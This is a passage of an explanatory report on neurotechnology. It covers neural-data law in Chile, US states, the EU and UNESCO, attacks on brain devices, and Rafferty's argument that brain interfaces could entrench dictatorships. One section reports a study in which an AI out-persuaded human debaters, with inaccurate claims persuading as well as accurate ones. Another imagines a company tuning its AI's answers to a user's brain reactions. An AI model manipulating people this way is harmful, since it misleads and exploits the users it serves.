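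The legal scholar Jan-Christoph Bublitz objected in 2022 that existing human rights protect the mind. International law makes freedom of thought absolute, so governments may not restrict it even in an emergency. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects mental integrity. Bublitz argued that adding vaguely defined rights could weaken the established ones. Supporters of new rights reply that courts have had little reason to work out how freedom of thought applies to machines that record brain activity, and that companies need more specific rules.

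Chile has tested both positions. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, then bought an EEG headset from Emotiv and sued the company for keeping his recordings on its servers and claiming the right to use anonymised versions for research. In 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and held that research use needs specific consent, even when the data are anonymous. The court relied on both the new wording and older rights to privacy and psychological integrity, so the ruling partly supports Bublitz's side.

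### State laws and their gaps

Four American states passed neural data laws in 2024 and 2025, and Vermont followed in 2026. The table draws mainly on Victory's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (2025). The details on consent come from Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), and those on court orders come from Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025).

| State | In force | What it does | What it leaves out |
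|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Requires consent before a company processes neural data | Data that nobody uses, or intends to use, to identify people |
| California | January 2025 | Lets people limit how a business uses their neural data | Data inferred from non-neural information, and use that infers nothing about the person |
| Montana | October 2025 | Requires consent, and a warrant or court-issued subpoena for government access | Pupil size, breathing and movement, and possibly most companies |
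| Connecticut | July 2026 | Treats neural data as sensitive | Signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord |
| Vermont | May 2026 | Lists six rights, including freedom of thought | Definitions, duties for companies and penalties |

If a company sells a headband that measures concentration using EEG, Connecticut's law covers the recordings. California's does too if the company uses them to draw conclusions about the wearer. Colorado's probably doesn't, because companies rarely use neural data to identify people. Montana added its rules to a genetic privacy law and kept that law's definition of which organisations it covers, so Victory warns that the rules may apply only to companies that handle genetic data.

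Suppose the company also sells a watch that estimates stress from the wearer's pulse. That estimate probably isn't neural data in any of the four states, although the company may learn more from it than from the headband. Victory therefore suggests that lawmakers concentrate on harmful uses. Widening the definition of neural data instead could bring every keyboard under the law, since typing also depends on signals from the brain.

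Vermont's bill would have let people sue, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). The final law, the Vermont Legislature's *H.814* (2026), has no such provision and leaves an advisory council to propose definitions by January 2027. Delaware's legislature has also passed a bill, though the governor hadn't signed it when Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) appeared.

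### National and international rules

The United States has no federal law on neural data. Its medical privacy law covers healthcare records but not data from most consumer devices, as Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) explains. The proposed MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study the subject but would not itself give people control over their data.

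Neuralink's participants have produced more than 50,000 hours of recordings. Even California's law exempts data from clinical trials that follow federal research rules, so participants' control over their recordings depends mainly on the consent forms they signed.

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices from design to disposal but isn't legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*).

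The European Union has no separate law on neural data. Its data protection law covers recordings linked to an identifiable person, with stricter rules for those that reveal something about health. The EU goes further than the American states on manipulation. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and the preamble mentions brain interfaces as a possible means. Companies that sell external brain stimulators to healthy people must meet the EU's strictest safety rules for medical devices.

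### Advertising, hacking and stimulation

The mildest form of manipulation needs only a device that reads brain activity. A company could show a headset wearer ten versions of an advertisement, measure which one held their attention and show them more like it. Advertisers already learn something similar from clicks and viewing times, so today's headsets would add little. The risk is greater if the same company runs the AI that the wearer consults all day, because it could adjust every answer to their reactions. Consent rules would not prevent this if the wearer had agreed to it. UNESCO's recommendation warns of products that influence behaviour or encourage dependency, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*.

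Outsiders could also exploit a device. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues tested what a malicious app could learn from a cheap EEG headset. They showed volunteers images such as bank cards, faces and digits, and looked for the brain response that comes about a third of a second after a person sees something familiar. The signal reduced the researchers' uncertainty about private facts by roughly 15% to 40%. For one digit of a PIN, that would be like narrowing ten possibilities to between four and seven.

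Attacks on implants could do more harm. In 2008 researchers used radio signals in a laboratory to make a heart defibrillator deliver a shock. Laurie Pycroft and colleagues described the equivalent threat to brain stimulators in 2016 and called it "brainjacking". An attacker could switch off a patient's treatment or raise the current until it caused pain or changed their mood. No criminal is publicly known to have done this.

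Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to show the FDA how they will find and fix security flaws. Some weaknesses are hard to remove because they come from useful features. Neuralink restored Noland Arbaugh's control of his cursor by changing the software, but an attacker who got into the update system could change it too. If only the patient could unlock the device, a doctor would be unable to access it in an emergency.

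The company that makes the device already has access without having to break in, and a later owner or a government could order it to use that access differently.

Stimulation can affect mood directly, as it did for the woman whose despair ended when doctors stopped the current. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues described a more precise implant for a woman with severe depression. It detected a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and responded with a few seconds of stimulation elsewhere in her brain, and her symptoms eased quickly. She had chosen the treatment, but a similar system could be set to respond to a different pattern for someone else's purposes. Although nobody has used stimulation to give a person a particular opinion, someone who feels less anxious may sign or buy things they would otherwise have refused.

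### Persuasion through a chat window

There is much better evidence that AI can change opinions through ordinary text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

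Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance, and could win up to £1,000. After two four-hour coaching sessions with the same AI, they were still 4.1 points behind it.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

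In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who usually talked for about 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long on a political advertisement.

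These results are awkward for advocates of a faster link to the brain. The AI won by delivering more information than a person could, and it was limited only by how fast people read. A device that wrote information into the brain more quickly would raise that limit without giving the person more time to check the information.

### Could interfaces make a dictatorship permanent?

In *A new x-risk factor*, Rafferty (2020) argued that brain-computer interfaces could help a totalitarian regime last indefinitely, and Rafferty (2021) repeated the case in a journal article. Dictatorships usually fall because citizens revolt, insiders defect or foreign armies invade. Devices that read from the brain could expose people who hide their disloyalty, and devices that write to it could punish or prevent disloyal thoughts. Nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Because democracies could still become dictatorships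 but dictatorships would no longer fall, the number of dictatorships would grow over time.

Rafferty multiplied five probabilities to estimate the risk this century:

0.70 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.0085, or just under 1%

In order, these are the chances that the technology becomes widespread, that some government uses it to control its population, that such regimes spread worldwide, that they reach nearly everyone, and that they last. Less cautious figures gave 5.4%. Rafferty was only moderately confident that the estimates were correct to within a factor of ten.

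The 70% now looks like the weakest number. Rafferty assumed a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2100, and that mind-reading and mind-controlling interfaces would be easier to build. Since then AI has advanced much faster than implants. In a reply to the post, Carl Shulman expected AGI to come first because experiments on brains are so difficult. A dictator with very capable AI could watch people through their phones and cameras and police them with machines, without putting implants in anyone's brain.

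Shulman also argued that each brain represents complex thoughts in its own way, which would make them difficult to read. Neuralink successfully moved a model from one participant to another, which suggests that some training carries over, but the model was for cursor control and the participants wanted it to work. Other commenters suggested that people might learn to think forbidden thoughts in forms the device didn't recognise, and that a dictator would still die and leave successors with different aims. Rafferty had suggested that a regime could put implants in its elite and even its heirs, though somebody would still have to control the devices.

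The same technology could also protect free societies. Shulman imagined soldiers proving their loyalty to a constitution, and national leaders proving that they had no secret weapons or AI programmes, which would make treaties much easier to enforce. But he thought Rafferty's 5% estimate of the chance of worldwide spread was too low, because one state could dominate by outgrowing the others.

Forcing implants on a whole population would be slow, expensive and visible. Rafferty also considered a government taking over devices that people chose to get. Musk's plan for billions of people to merge with AI would put those devices in place, and a later government would only need access to the software.
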